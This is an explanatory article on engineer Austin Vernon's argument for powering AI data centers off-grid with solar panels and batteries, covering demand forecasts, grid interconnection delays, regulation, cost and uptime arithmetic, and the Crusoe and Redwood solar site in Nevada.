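# Austin Vernon on powering AI data centers

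## Who Austin Vernon is and how much power AI needs

Austin Vernon is an American engineer who writes about energy and industry and runs Standard Thermal, a startup that stores solar energy as heat in piles of dirt, as its chief executive. In April 2024 he published an essay, *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, arguing for powering data centers with solar panels and batteries. An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. An "off-grid" site generates all its electricity on or beside the site and has no line to the public network.

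The largest AI sites now need about as much electricity as a big city. How well solar panels and batteries could supply such a site depends on how much power it uses and how much that varies from hour to hour.

### Vernon's background and writings

Vernon started his blog in May 2021. His first posts explained hash functions and the Bitcoin white paper, and within a few months he had moved on to tunnels, geothermal drilling and solar power. He later wrote about nuclear regulation, navy shipbuilding and the history of Standard Oil. In *FAQ*, Vernon (2021) calls himself "a guy that loves to learn about new things" and lists engineering, software, economics, investing and the Toyota Production System as particular interests. He admits that his posts are not always consistent with one another.

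Vernon's longest statement on energy is a June 2022 policy paper written with Eli Dourado. *Energy Superabundance* (Vernon and Dourado 2022) asks what people would do with far more energy than they have now. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, published the paper, and Dourado was then a senior research fellow there. The two argue that cheap energy lowers the cost of existing goods and, more importantly, makes new kinds of goods worth producing. They therefore consider replacing fossil fuels with clean sources too modest an aim, and want energy production to grow at least tenfold. They set the threshold of "superabundance" at 40 kilowatts per person. Americans used 9.2 kilowatts each in 2019 and Icelanders 20.5, counting all energy, including the fuel in cars and furnaces. The paper, which came out five months before ChatGPT, has chapters on transportation,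 farming, water, materials and new cities, but none on computing.

Standard Thermal gives Vernon a commercial interest in the subject. In August 2025, Vernon wrote that he had led the company for about two years, so he was probably already running it when he published the data center essay. It had three permanent employees and a 100-kilowatt test site in Oklahoma, and Orca Sciences was incubating it. Its product combines a solar array that needs no grid connection with storage that holds heat for months, so Vernon stands to gain if buyers come to trust off-grid solar. But his business overlaps only partly with data centers. The customers he describes are isolated users of propane and fuel oil, owners of oversized solar arrays and, later, converted coal plants. He also expects batteries, which he does not sell, to provide much of the daily storage.

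Only one of the essays on Vernon's blog has data centers in its title. A few others bear on the question through AI or through solar power:

- June 2022: *Energy Superabundance*, with Dourado.
- April 18, 2024: *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*. Vernon's one-line summary is that solar and batteries "can be compelling with optimized designs".
- December 23, 2024: *Integrating AI Agents into Companies*, on how firms should reorganize to use AI's speed.
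- July 5, 2025: *AI's Impact on the Physical World*, on self-driving freight vehicles and delivery drones.
- July 16, 2025: *Are Volcanoes a Risk to Solar Dominated Grids?*, in which he concludes that grids would probably cope.
- August 18, 2025: *Expanding the Universal Marginal Energy Source*, the case for using solar power directly, without the grid.
- August 18, 2025: *Building Ultra Cheap Energy Storage for Solar PV*, the essay on Standard Thermal.

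### Power, energy and steady demand

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A machine that draws 1 megawatt (MW) uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy every hour, 24 MWh a day and 8,760 MWh a year. Average power is therefore the yearly total divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, uses Seattle as an example. The city uses about 9 million MWh a year, which works out to an average of about 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt (GW). National totals are usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million MWh. A steady 1 GW is 8.76 TWh a year.

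An average doesn't show when power is produced or used. A solar farm can produce exactly as much energy over a year as a data center uses, but it produces nothing at night, when the data center is still running. *The AI Power Surge*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says owners run data centers day and night, as close to full capacity as they can, because, like refinery owners, they want the highest return on expensive equipment.

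Rough arithmetic shows how strong that reason is. Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion, for a campus of about 1 GW. If we assume for illustration that the owner writes this off evenly over five years, the buildings and equipment cost about $730,000 an hour. Electricity, at an assumed $100 per MWh, costs $100,000 an hour. An owner who switched the site off to save on power would therefore waste about seven dollars for every dollar saved. This helps Vernon's proposal because such an owner can pay a lot for electricity, but it also hurts the proposal because the owner would tolerate very few hours without power.

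Demand is nearly, but not perfectly, constant. Epoch AI describes an arrangement in which a data center gets power it could not otherwise have had by sharply reducing its load for the 1 to 5 percent of the time when the grid is under most strain. Somsubhra Ghosh, an electrical engineer, goes further, writing that operators can schedule AI work flexibly and usually care less about uptime (the share of hours in which the site has power to run) than operators of traditional data centers do. This claim is hard to reconcile with the cost of idle chips, at least the newest and most expensive ones. It is more plausible for work that can wait, such as a training run that can stop and resume.

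### From one chip to a 1 GW campus

A modern AI chip draws 700 to 1,200 watts, according to Ghosh. The chips sit close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 cabinet, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as its standard case. The cabinet is a little over 2 meters tall, covers about half a square meter of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A cabinet in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

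Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and air cannot carry it away fast enough. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers expel it outdoors. Pumps and chillers also use electricity. The calculation below adds 20 percent to the computers' power draw for cooling and electrical losses, a round figure chosen for illustration.

1. One cabinet draws 100 kilowatts. Divided among 72 chips, that is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the other electronics in the cabinet.
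2. Cooling and losses raise the cabinet to 120 kilowatts and each chip to about 1.7.
3. A campus supplied with 1 GW, which is a million kilowatts, can therefore run about 8,300 cabinets, or 600,000 chips.
4. Over a year at full load the campus uses 8.76 million MWh.

The same gigawatt would run about 650,000 chips if cooling and losses added only 10 percent to the chips' power use, and about 510,000 if they added 40 percent.

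Some published sizes for real projects leave out this overhead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry, lists two OpenAI campuses, one of 1.4 GW in Shackelford County, Texas, and one of 1.3 GW in New Mexico, counting only the computing equipment. With the 20 percent overhead assumed above, the sites would need about 1.7 and 1.6 GW. The largest planned data center that Epoch AI knew of when it published its guide was Microsoft's Fairwater, at an estimated 3.3 GW.

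### US demand now and in the forecasts

The usual baseline is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure of 176 TWh for all US data centers in 2023, about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. The laboratory is run for the US government, and the figure is cited here from the Belfer Center, a policy research center at Harvard. Averaged over the year's 8,760 hours, 176 TWh is about 20 GW. AI accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI estimated, apparently in late 2025, that US AI data centers were using around 5 GW.

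Forecasts run from double the 2023 total to far more. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cites a range that the US Department of Energy drew from the major projections. The highest figure is a goal rather than a forecast. It is the amount of new power that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants for data centers around the world, as Colvin (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

| Source | What the figure covers | Published figure | Average power, converted here |
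|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, cited by the Belfer Center | All US data centers, 2028 | 325–580 TWh a year | 37–66 GW |
| Epoch AI | US AI data centers, late 2027 | 20–30 GW | – |
| Department of Energy, cited by the America First Policy Institute | Growth in US data center demand by 2030 | about 35–108 GW | – |
| Altman's reported goal, from Colvin | New power for data centers worldwide by 2033 | 250 GW | – |

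Much of the spread between estimates comes from what each one counts. Epoch AI leaves out the data centers that store files and run websites, Berkeley Lab includes them, and the Department of Energy's range covers only growth on top of existing demand. Figures in gigawatts can also mean the most a site could draw, which is higher than its average over a year. Epoch AI's and Berkeley Lab's forecasts agree fairly well if we account for these differences. If other data centers keep using about 20 GW, as in 2023, Epoch AI's estimate implies a total of 40 to 50 GW in late 2027, which is within Berkeley Lab's range for 2028.

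The rest is disagreement about how much companies will build. Going from 5 GW to between 20 and 30 GW in two years means that AI's demand at least doubles each year, and a small change in that rate makes a large difference by 2030. Announcements are a poor guide to how much will be built. The White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity* (2026) lists over $3 trillion in recently announced investments, but it includes any project with a data center or AI component. Epoch AI notes that the developer Crusoe cut its planned Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. The Belfer Center reports that companies in some regions have delayed projects for lack of available power, so forecasting demand partly means forecasting how fast electricity can be supplied.

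None of these figures separates training, in which a company creates a model, from inference, in which the finished model answers users. Epoch AI expects the largest single training run to need the equivalent of 2.5 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips within two years. That is about half of Fairwater's planned capacity, and half of Fairwater's power is roughly 1.6 GW. Inference is harder to postpone because users need immediate responses, but it does not have to run near them. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words. Training and inference could both run where land and sunshine are plentiful.

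Vernon gives no forecast of AI's electricity demand in gigawatts in his essays on AI agents, freight and solar power. The electricity problem in the freight essay is how to charge trucks. He clearly expects heavy use of AI, though. In the essay on agents, he writes that a model can do in minutes what takes a competent person a day, and he foresees decades of change as firms reorganize around that speed.

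In August 2025 Vernon considered new uses for cheap solar power. He writes that factories will soon be able to make nearly 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, and that installing them at that pace would quickly saturate electric grids unless new uses appear. He names vehicles, stationary batteries, chemical feedstocks and heat, but not data centers, which would fit into the supply he describes. At an assumed capacity factor of 20 percent (average output as a share of the maximum), a year's production of panels would average 200 GW, about seven times the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for American AI in 2027. This comparison doesn't account for battery losses or the extra panels that cloudy weeks require.

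## Why Vernon would avoid the grid

In the same August 2025 essay, *Expanding the Universal Marginal Energy Source*, Vernon calls the electric grid "a premium service", too expensive and inflexible for many new uses of energy. He writes that connecting a power plant to the grid adds several hundred dollars per kilowatt to the plant's capital cost and can add years to the project. Customers then pay for transmission (the long high-voltage lines) and distribution (the local wires). He says the wholesale price, which power plants earn, is less than half of what customers pay.

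Vernon doesn't mention data centers here, and his argument only partly applies to them. The connection costs and delays he describes fall on the power plant, while a data center goes through a separate process to connect to the grid. The price gap is also for customers in general, and the markup for a large data center is probably smaller because it usually draws power directly from high-voltage lines and makes little use of local wires. Vernon notes that aluminum smelters and other very large users typically have their own power plants or get subsidized prices.

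For an AI company, a delay in getting power matters much more than the price of electricity. Suppose that leaving the grid halved the cost of electricity from $100 to $50 per MWh. A 1 GW campus would save about $440 million a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of its buildings and equipment at $32 billion, or $6.4 billion a year over five years. If a finished campus waited one year for power, the loss would therefore equal almost fifteen years of savings. A sensible owner wouldn't buy the chips that early, so much of the loss would be postponed revenue rather than idle hardware, but the delay would still cost more than the higher electricity price.

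### Permits and power lines

Vernon was writing about regulatory delays well before he ran a solar company. He summed up his October 2021 post, *Arcane Regulations Slow America's Energy Shift*, as "Solar and wind are cheap, but hard to permit."

Ten months later, Vernon (2022) explained in *The Nuts and Bolts of Siting and Building Power Lines* why long lines are so slow to build. Farmers get one payment for letting a line cross their land and then have to work around the towers permanently. Most sign anyway. Owners who hold out may get up to ten times the first offer because the developer is in a hurry. Others refuse to negotiate and force the company to use eminent domain, the legal procedure for taking private land for public use. Land is commonly about 10 percent of a project's cost, and eminent domain can double or triple the land cost.

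His main example is Grain Belt, a planned 700-mile line from southwest Kansas to Indiana. By spring 2022 its developer claimed agreements with 1,200 of the 1,700 landowners on the route. Vernon estimated that the line could carry electricity for about $10 per MWh, so subsidized Kansas wind power would have cost about $25 per MWh delivered. But while state politics held up the project, new solar farms were often selling power for less than $30 per MWh before subsidies, and they could be built much closer to the customer. He concluded that local generation and storage were getting cheaper much faster than transmission.

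This is not yet an argument for leaving the grid. In 2022 Vernon wanted local upgrades, usually lines of under 100 miles, because the people near them share in the benefits. Many data centers need only this kind of upgrade. Long lines affect them less directly, when a region cannot import enough power to meet demand. Other researchers agree with Vernon about long lines. The Roosevelt Project's *Crossed Wires* (2024) found that multi-state projects often take a decade or more from the first proposal to the last permit.

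### How a data center gets a grid connection

The details vary by utility, but a large site generally goes through four steps.

1. **Application.** The developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. The utility has to work out whether the project is real, since developers can ask for power at more sites than they mean to build. In the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, utilities pass these requests on once a year for PJM's long-term demand forecast. Twelve utilities did so in September 2026, mostly for data centers, and PJM (2026) then began judging how likely the projects were to materialize.
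2. **Study.** Engineers model the network with the new site on it, including at times of peak demand and with a line or transformer out of service, to find what would overload. Other applicants complicate the work, because each project changes the results for its neighbors.
3. **Upgrades and terms.** The study produces a list of equipment to add, and the parties settle who pays and on what conditions. Talks can fail at this point. Microsoft and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood took disputes over service terms in Wisconsin and Illinois to federal regulators, as Howland (2026) reported in August.
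4. **Construction.** The utility orders transformers and switchgear and builds the substation. If the site also needs a new line, the landowners come back into the story.

PJM (2026) projects that studying new power plants and service for large users will take two years, before any construction. There is no official average wait for a data center there because PJM keeps a queue for power plants but not for customers.

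The queue for power plants also affects data centers, because a utility can't serve a new gigawatt of demand without enough generation. In late September PJM began studying 617 plants and storage projects totaling nearly 169 GW. PJM (2026) expects each study to take one to two years. In the central United States, the grid operator MISO has about 125 GW of generation and storage waiting. Those projects faced further delay until federal regulators approved a change to the study process in November, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*. Despite ongoing reforms, the trade group Advanced Energy United had found no evidence by June that operators were processing requests any faster, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*.

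Vernon's estimate of "years" is therefore about right for power plants, and it looks right for data centers in PJM's region too. An off-grid site skips all four steps.

### Federal and Texas rules

The federal rules are unsettled. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect large users. The law firm Foley notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) that the orders do not themselves change any operator's rules. They cover study procedures, cost transparency, flexible users, and sites that share a location with a power plant. Latitude Media reports that they do not affect deals already under negotiation. Utilities outside the six regions are exempt for now, though Linklaters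 (2026) notes that FERC may turn to them later.

FERC proposes to count a customer as a "large load" if it has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site and connects at 69 kilovolts or more, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Nearly every AI campus on the grid would qualify, but an off-grid campus would not because it has no grid connection.

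The operators filed their answers on November 16. PJM proposed to study power plants and large users together and finish in one year instead of two. It would also ask for money and proof of readiness earlier, to drive out speculative projects. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow both new generation and customer connections. He works for an association of corporate energy buyers, so he speaks for the customers waiting to connect. FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan in October. One part would have let PJM cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC found this part intruded on the states' authority and looked discriminatory. A developer choosing a site in the region today can't know which rules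 will apply when the site is ready.

Most of Texas has its own grid, which these orders don't cover. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, covers new customers of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they are seeking the same connection elsewhere in the state. The utility must also be able to cut power to sites that connect after 2025 during a grid emergency.

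### A six-month array, scaled up

Vernon's own evidence on speed is the 100-kilowatt solar array that powers Standard Thermal's test site in Oklahoma. He writes that the company finished it within six months of deciding to build, including the time for permits and deliveries. Construction took only the last few weeks. The company did the engineering, purchasing and building itself. He credits the speed partly to the simple design and the lack of a grid connection, and partly to "clever (and lucky) planning".

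The array is tiny by AI standards. At a capacity factor of 20 percent, it averages 20 kilowatts, about a sixth of what one Nvidia cabinet and its cooling need. A 1 GW campus would need 5 GW of panels, or fifty thousand Oklahoma arrays, plus more to cover battery losses and bad weather.

Larger projects should keep some of the speed. Solar arrays consist of identical blocks, so a builder can put many crews to work at once, and the design effort doesn't grow with the number of blocks. Skipping the grid study also helps a large project more than a small one, because small arrays rarely require rebuilding a substation.

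Land is harder. With panels of 21 percent efficiency, Vernon's figure for today's mass market, 100 kW takes about an eighth of an acre of panel surface. A 100 MW array takes about 120 acres and a 5 GW one about 5,900, or nine square miles, not counting the gaps between rows. The developer has to buy that land from its owners, who can hold out for a better price. They can't block the project as easily as the owners along a power line can, because the developer can buy elsewhere.

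Equipment could also be a problem, because Vernon found that nobody makes code-compliant gear at scale for an off-grid array that supplies direct current. The solar industry developed around inverters that feed alternating current into the grid, and these usually contain the safety devices. Standard Thermal had to buy some discontinued parts on eBay and design its own controllers. A buyer of several gigawatts can't buy equipment that way. It could persuade manufacturers to start a product line, or accept the extra cost of "grid-forming" inverters, which can run a site's electrical system without an outside grid.

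A more relevant estimate comes from a late-2024 report by a team that included researchers from Stripe, Anthropic and Tesla. The team estimates, in a passage Shadow quotes in a forum post, that a large off-grid solar site would take around two years, with one to two years for land and permits and one to two for construction. Those ranges add up to two to four years, so "around two" assumes that everything goes well. That would still be faster than two years of study followed by construction, but the advantage is much smaller than the Oklahoma array suggests. Developers who leave the grid for natural gas, as Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers* (2026) describes, have to wait for turbines instead.

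### What an off-grid site gives up

Grid-connected data centers normally have two sources of power, the public network and their own generators. An off-grid site can't fall back on the network, so its owner has to build enough spare equipment to get the same protection. But grid-connected sites already pay for a great deal of backup too. On July 22, 2026, after a routine disturbance on the transmission network, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their generators without warning, which PJM (2026) calls the largest such transfer in its history. PJM now wants to require large computing sites to stay connected through such disturbances, another condition that an off-grid owner avoids.

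The off-grid owner can't sell surplus power either. This matters especially for solar, since an array large enough for December produces far too much in June. But the lost income may be modest, because the surplus comes on sunny days, when every other solar farm in the region is producing too. Selling it would also require the grid connection Vernon wants to avoid. He would rather store the excess as heat.

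Flexible connections are a more serious challenge to his case. Much of the delay on the grid comes from planning for a few hours of extreme demand. Under the arrangement Epoch AI describes, a data center that cuts its draw during those hours, 88 to 438 a year, may get connected before the utility finishes its upgrades. Even if the whole 1 GW campus shut down for 438 hours a year, the idle buildings and equipment would cost about $320 million annually. Twenty years of these shutdowns would cost as much as waiting one year for a connection. With batteries or generators on site, most of the computers could keep running during those hours.

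Verrus, a company owned by Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, is trying to build data centers for this purpose. Volts, an energy podcast and newsletter, says Verrus wants a site that can ramp up and down as the grid requires. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, predicts that customers who arrive ready to do this will get power sooner. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that several grid operators made flexibility a focus of their November filings. These are still predictions and proposals, and the October ruling shows that the law is unsettled. But if flexible connections become routine, a data center's strongest reason to leave the grid will weaken considerably.

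Vernon doesn't rule out using some grid power. He expects many uses of cheap solar to be "fully or partially off-grid", and his two industrial examples, a titanium processor in West Virginia and a steel mill in California, plan to get most but not all of their power from solar and storage. The solar panels and batteries bought for an off-grid site would also make it a good flexible customer if it connected to the grid.

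### Local opposition

Data center developers face local opposition whatever power source they choose. A poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, found that 75 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, a shift of more than 40 points in a year. Verrus has met local opposition in Michigan and Oregon, although its design is meant to reduce strain on the grid.

Solar farms face the same problem. Brookings (2024) reports that when Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed wind and solar developers in 2023, the two leading reasons they gave for cancelling projects were grid connection and local ordinances or zoning. Going off-grid removes only the first. *Barriers to Building*, from FAS, reports that developers in the laboratory's 2024 survey ranked connection delays and upgrade costs above permitting, which better supports Vernon's case.

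An off-grid solar campus needs approval for both a data center and thousands of acres of panels, so opponents can object to either. Ohio State University's *Utility Scale Wind and Solar Development* (2021) explains that an Ohio law in force since October 2021 lets county governments declare areas off limits to large solar and wind farms, and gives residents a public hearing and a right to reject individual projects. But a developer who doesn't need the grid can at least look for a county that wants the project, even one without a substation.

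## Running a data center on solar panels and batteries

Vernon's case for off-grid data centers depends on "optimized designs", and his August 2025 essays describe an optimized solar array and what it should cost. He wrote them with factories and heat storage in mind, but a data center could buy the same array.

### Vernon's prices for panels and batteries

Vernon starts from the 2025 edition of investment bank Lazard's annual cost report, which puts the best-case levelized cost of a large US solar farm at $38 per MWh. Running the farm accounts for $4 of that, and building it, at $1,150 per kilowatt, accounts for the other $34. Panels make up $200 to $250 of the $1,150 in the United States but would cost about $80 on the world market.

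Most of Vernon's savings come from parts of the system other than the panels. Preparing electricity for the grid and connecting to it costs more than $300 per kilowatt, so he would put the array next to its customer and leave out the inverters, transformers and substation. He would also drop the trackers, the moving mounts that turn panels toward the sun. Nearly flat panels on light racks catch less wind and need half as much wiring. They also take up one-third to one-half as much land, because the rows can sit close together. Each panel produces less electricity this way. Vernon had listed trackers among the ways to get more out of a solar farm in *Solar PV's Path to Dominance* in July 2021, but panels are now cheap enough that he would rather buy more of them.

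Vernon estimates that such an array costs $100 to $150 per kilowatt excluding the panels, or $300 to $350 with them in the US, and that its levelized cost is as little as $16 per MWh. These figures are consistent with Lazard's. If construction's contribution to the levelized cost falls in proportion to the cost of the array, it is $9 or $10 per MWh, and operations add about $2. The remaining $4 or $5 allows for flat panels producing a quarter to a third less than tracking ones. The evidence is limited, though, because Standard Thermal's own array is only 100 kilowatts. The $16 also assumes that the owner uses everything the array produces. Standard Thermal can come close to that because it stores summer heat for winter, but a data center with batteries can't.

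Vernon expects installed battery prices to fall well below $100 per kilowatt-hour everywhere, as they already have in China. He calculates that at $100, the battery itself adds less than $50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour that passes through it. He also thinks batteries that run for ten to twenty hours are feasible, partly because cells in China could soon cost $30 per kilowatt-hour. American prices are still higher, which he blames on tariffs, permits and the electrical code. He places himself "well into the 99th percentile of battery optimists", so a cautious buyer might budget for higher prices.

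### A 100 MW example

Vernon's prices are enough to cost a simple site. The example and its assumptions are not his.

1. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day.
2. At a capacity factor of 20 percent, 500 MW of panels produce that much on an average day. They cost $150–175 million.
3. If the panels run the site directly for eight hours, batteries have to run it for the other 16. That takes 1,600 MWh of storage, which costs $160 million.
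4. The total is $310–335 million, or a little over $3 per watt of demand.

The batteries also lose some energy, so at a round-trip efficiency of 90 percent, the site would need about 37 MW more panels, costing another $11–13 million. Before those losses, electricity would cost about $49 per MWh. The solar power would cost $16 per MWh, and the batteries would add $50 per MWh for the two thirds of the power that goes through them.

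The data center costs far more than its power supply. Casey Handmer, whose startup Terraform Industries works on making fuel from solar power, estimated in 2024 that a data center costs about $50 per watt. At that price, the 100 MW site costs $5 billion, and its panels and batteries add 6 or 7 percent. They add about 10 percent at $32 per watt, the cost implied by Epoch AI's figure for the Abilene campus. Handmer estimated that round-the-clock solar power costs just under $4 per watt.

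The result does not depend heavily on Vernon's cheap array. A conventional solar farm at $1,150 per kilowatt would bring the total to $735 million, still less than a quarter of the cost of the data center at Epoch AI's lower figure. The amount of storage matters more. ITPro's *Could all data centers go solar?* quotes an estimate that batteries for a 100 MW data center would add about $1 billion, six times the battery cost above. That would buy 100 hours of storage at $100 per kilowatt-hour, rather than 16, or 33 hours at $300. The estimate must therefore be based on more expensive batteries, longer periods without sun, or both.

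### Winter and land

The example works on an average day, but flat panels do especially badly in winter because the sun is low in the sky. If they produce half as much in December as they do on average over the year, the owner needs 1,000 MW of panels, and the batteries still power the site for only one night. Another full day of storage takes 2,400 MWh more.

| Design for a steady 100 MW | Panels | Batteries | Capital cost | Share of a $3.2 billion data center |
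|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average day | 500 MW | 1,600 MWh | $310–335 million | about 10% |
| Average December day | 1,000 MW | 1,600 MWh | $460–510 million | 14–16% |
| December, plus one extra day of storage | 1,000 MW | 4,000 MWh | $700–750 million | 22–23% |

Doubling the array means the site can use only half of its output over the year, so the solar power it does use costs $32 per MWh instead of $16, and the total rises to about $65. This is probably still cheap enough for an AI company. Much farther north, this approach stops being reasonable. Vernon writes that arrays at high latitudes can produce five or six times as much in summer as in winter, so a site there might need three times as many panels as an average day requires. Wind would help because, as Vernon pointed out in 2021, it often blows harder in winter and at night. Sirgo's MIT thesis, *A Techno-Economic Assessment of Hybrid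 Renewable Energy and Battery Storage Systems*, models data centers that combine solar, wind, and batteries.

Estimates of the land needed vary with the layout. Handmer estimates 20,000 acres for a 1 GW data center, or 2,000 for one of 100 MW. The source quoted by ITPro gives 20 to 30 acres per megawatt, or 2,000 to 3,000 acres for 100 MW (the article's figure of 200 to 300 is an arithmetic error). Vernon's flat panels would need much less, about 590 acres for 500 MW of panels or 1,200 for 1,000 MW, plus some space for access. Even 3,000 acres at an assumed $10,000 an acre would cost $30 million, about 1 percent of the price of the data center. Finding thousands of contiguous acres in a sunny county that will allow the project is a bigger problem than the price of the land.

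### Why the last few percent cost most

Idle chips are expensive enough to justify a lot of spare equipment, but not an unlimited amount. With Epoch AI's construction cost spread over five years, an idle data center wastes about $730 for every MWh it doesn't use. For a 100 MW site, one percentage point of uptime is 88 hours a year, worth $6.4 million. Assuming, as a round figure, that panels and batteries cost their owner 10 percent of their purchase price each year, an extra point of uptime justifies spending up to $64 million on them.

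The first batteries are easy to justify because the data center uses them every night. A megawatt-hour (MWh) of storage costs $100,000, or $10,000 a year, which works out to $27 per MWh delivered over 365 nights. A battery needed only on the five darkest days of the year costs $2,000 per MWh delivered, so it is cheaper to let the chips sit idle. Using the battery and idling the chips cost the same when the battery fills and empties about 14 times a year.

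Extra panels have the same problem. On a day when panels produce a quarter of their usual output, an extra megawatt yields just 1.2 MWh. To pay for itself, it would have to supply power the site needs on about 37 such days a year, or about 19 days with half the usual output. Overbuilding therefore works well for a long, mediocre winter but poorly for a rare week of heavy cloud. Vernon raised a similar doubt about solar farms on the grid in 2021, writing that an array big enough to deliver full power through a cloudy day at the winter solstice "may not be cost-effective".

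Going from 99 to 99.9 percent uptime is worth up to $58 million on these assumptions. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth less than $6 million, which would buy about 35 minutes of batteries. These limits are too low for an owner whose chips earn much more than they cost. If an idle hour costs twice as much as assumed here, a battery pays for itself with seven uses a year instead of 14. A customer may also insist on higher uptime than the owner would otherwise choose.

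Vernon suggests that industrial customers could also cut demand on the cloudiest days so that they need fewer panels. A data center could do this by pausing training and keeping enough chips on to answer users. It would still pay for the idle chips, but it could avoid a complete shutdown.

At least one study finds that firm power from solar and batteries alone is much more expensive than the example suggests. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* concludes that adding hydrogen storage to a 1 GW off-grid site would save $1.1 billion a year compared with using only solar and batteries. That saving alone is $126 per MWh, about twice the full cost of electricity in the December design above. At the same 10 percent annual charge, it corresponds to about $11 per watt of equipment, which is hard to reconcile with Handmer's $4. The estimates probably differ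 because they treat the worst weeks of the year differently, when the last few hours of uptime determine the size of the whole system.

### Designs with and without gas backup

The best-known published design, from the late-2024 report *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, avoids those weeks by burning gas. Baranko led the team behind the report, which included researchers from Stripe, Anthropic and Tesla. A Heatmap article that Brouwer excerpts calls off-grid solar "strangely absent" from the discussion until the report came out, although AI companies were already considering restarted nuclear plants and off-grid gas turbines. Vernon had published his essay eight months earlier.

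In the Baranko design, solar panels and batteries supply about 90 percent of the energy and gas generators about 10 percent. The generators replace the batteries and panels that are hardest to justify because they would be used only a few days a year. The team modeled three scenarios. In *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, a later article in North American Clean Energy, members of the team explain that they concentrated on data centers with flexible reliability needs. They also give a building time of 12 to 18 months, shorter than the roughly two years in the original report.

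*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) credits Baranko and colleagues with popularizing off-grid AI, but says nobody has proved it in practice. Solar panels and batteries are mass-market products, and their makers didn't design them to work together in a large central system. The paper predicts that combining them will require software for problems engineers haven't met yet.

In January 2026 Handmer and a coauthor, Weickert, proposed a data center powered only by solar panels and batteries, with everything running on direct current. Without gas, the owner doesn't need a fuel supply or have to wait for turbines. But the data center must get through bad weather using only its panels and batteries or by idling chips, so the design makes most sense in a desert or for work that can pause.

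### Keeping everything in direct current

Solar panels produce direct current, batteries store it and computer chips run on it. But data centers have traditionally been designed for the grid, which uses alternating current. In a conventional design, an inverter turns the solar power into alternating current. An uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that protects the computers from brief outages, usually converts it to direct current and back. Power supplies near the chips then convert it to direct current again. Each conversion loses some energy and adds equipment to buy and cool.

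An off-grid site can skip most of this. pv magazine's *High-voltage DC design targets AI data center costs* (2026) reports an estimate from Enteligent, a California company, that distributing power as 800-volt direct current would save a 10 MW AI data center $5.8 million in construction and $711,000 a year in operation. The construction savings come from leaving out the uninterruptible power supplies and the units that distribute power to each rack. At the same rate, a 100 MW site would save $58 million in construction, enough to buy nearly 180 MW of panels at Vernon's prices. Enteligent sells equipment for direct-current systems, so its estimate is likely to be favorable.

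Engineers have been studying the combination for a while. In *Carbon Free Data Centers Through Solar Photovoltaic Generation*, a 2024 master's project at Duke University, Biehl and Drewyer modeled solar, batteries and direct-current distribution at a data center in Nevada. They finished it eight days after Vernon published his essay. The weak point is still the supply of parts, which was a problem even for Vernon's small array in Oklahoma.

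### The Crusoe and Redwood site in Nevada

The closest thing to a working test is in Sparks, Nevada, where the developer Crusoe runs AI computers on the campus of Redwood Materials, a battery recycler. Solar panels from a company called Erthos lie directly on the ground, an even simpler layout than Vernon's racks. Used electric-car batteries store 63 MWh. The companies built the site in just under four months and opened it in June 2025, according to Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale*. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* attributes some of the speed to low-voltage transformers, which are easier to get than high-voltage ones.

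Crusoe (2026) reports that the system was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, which amounts to about 41 hours of downtime. A standard of 99.9 percent would have allowed five hours. The period ran from summer to midwinter, so it included the shortest days of the year. Neither company has said how much of the downtime came from bad weather and how much from faults or maintenance, so it is hard to tell whether more panels would have helped.

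In Spector's *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout*, a Crusoe spokesperson says the data centers also used grid power as backup to reach 99.9 percent. Spector considers 99.2 percent commendable for a system that runs only on solar, but below the usual standard for AI. The project is therefore good evidence that solar and used batteries can run AI chips day and night for most of the year, but it is not an example of a data center that runs without the grid.

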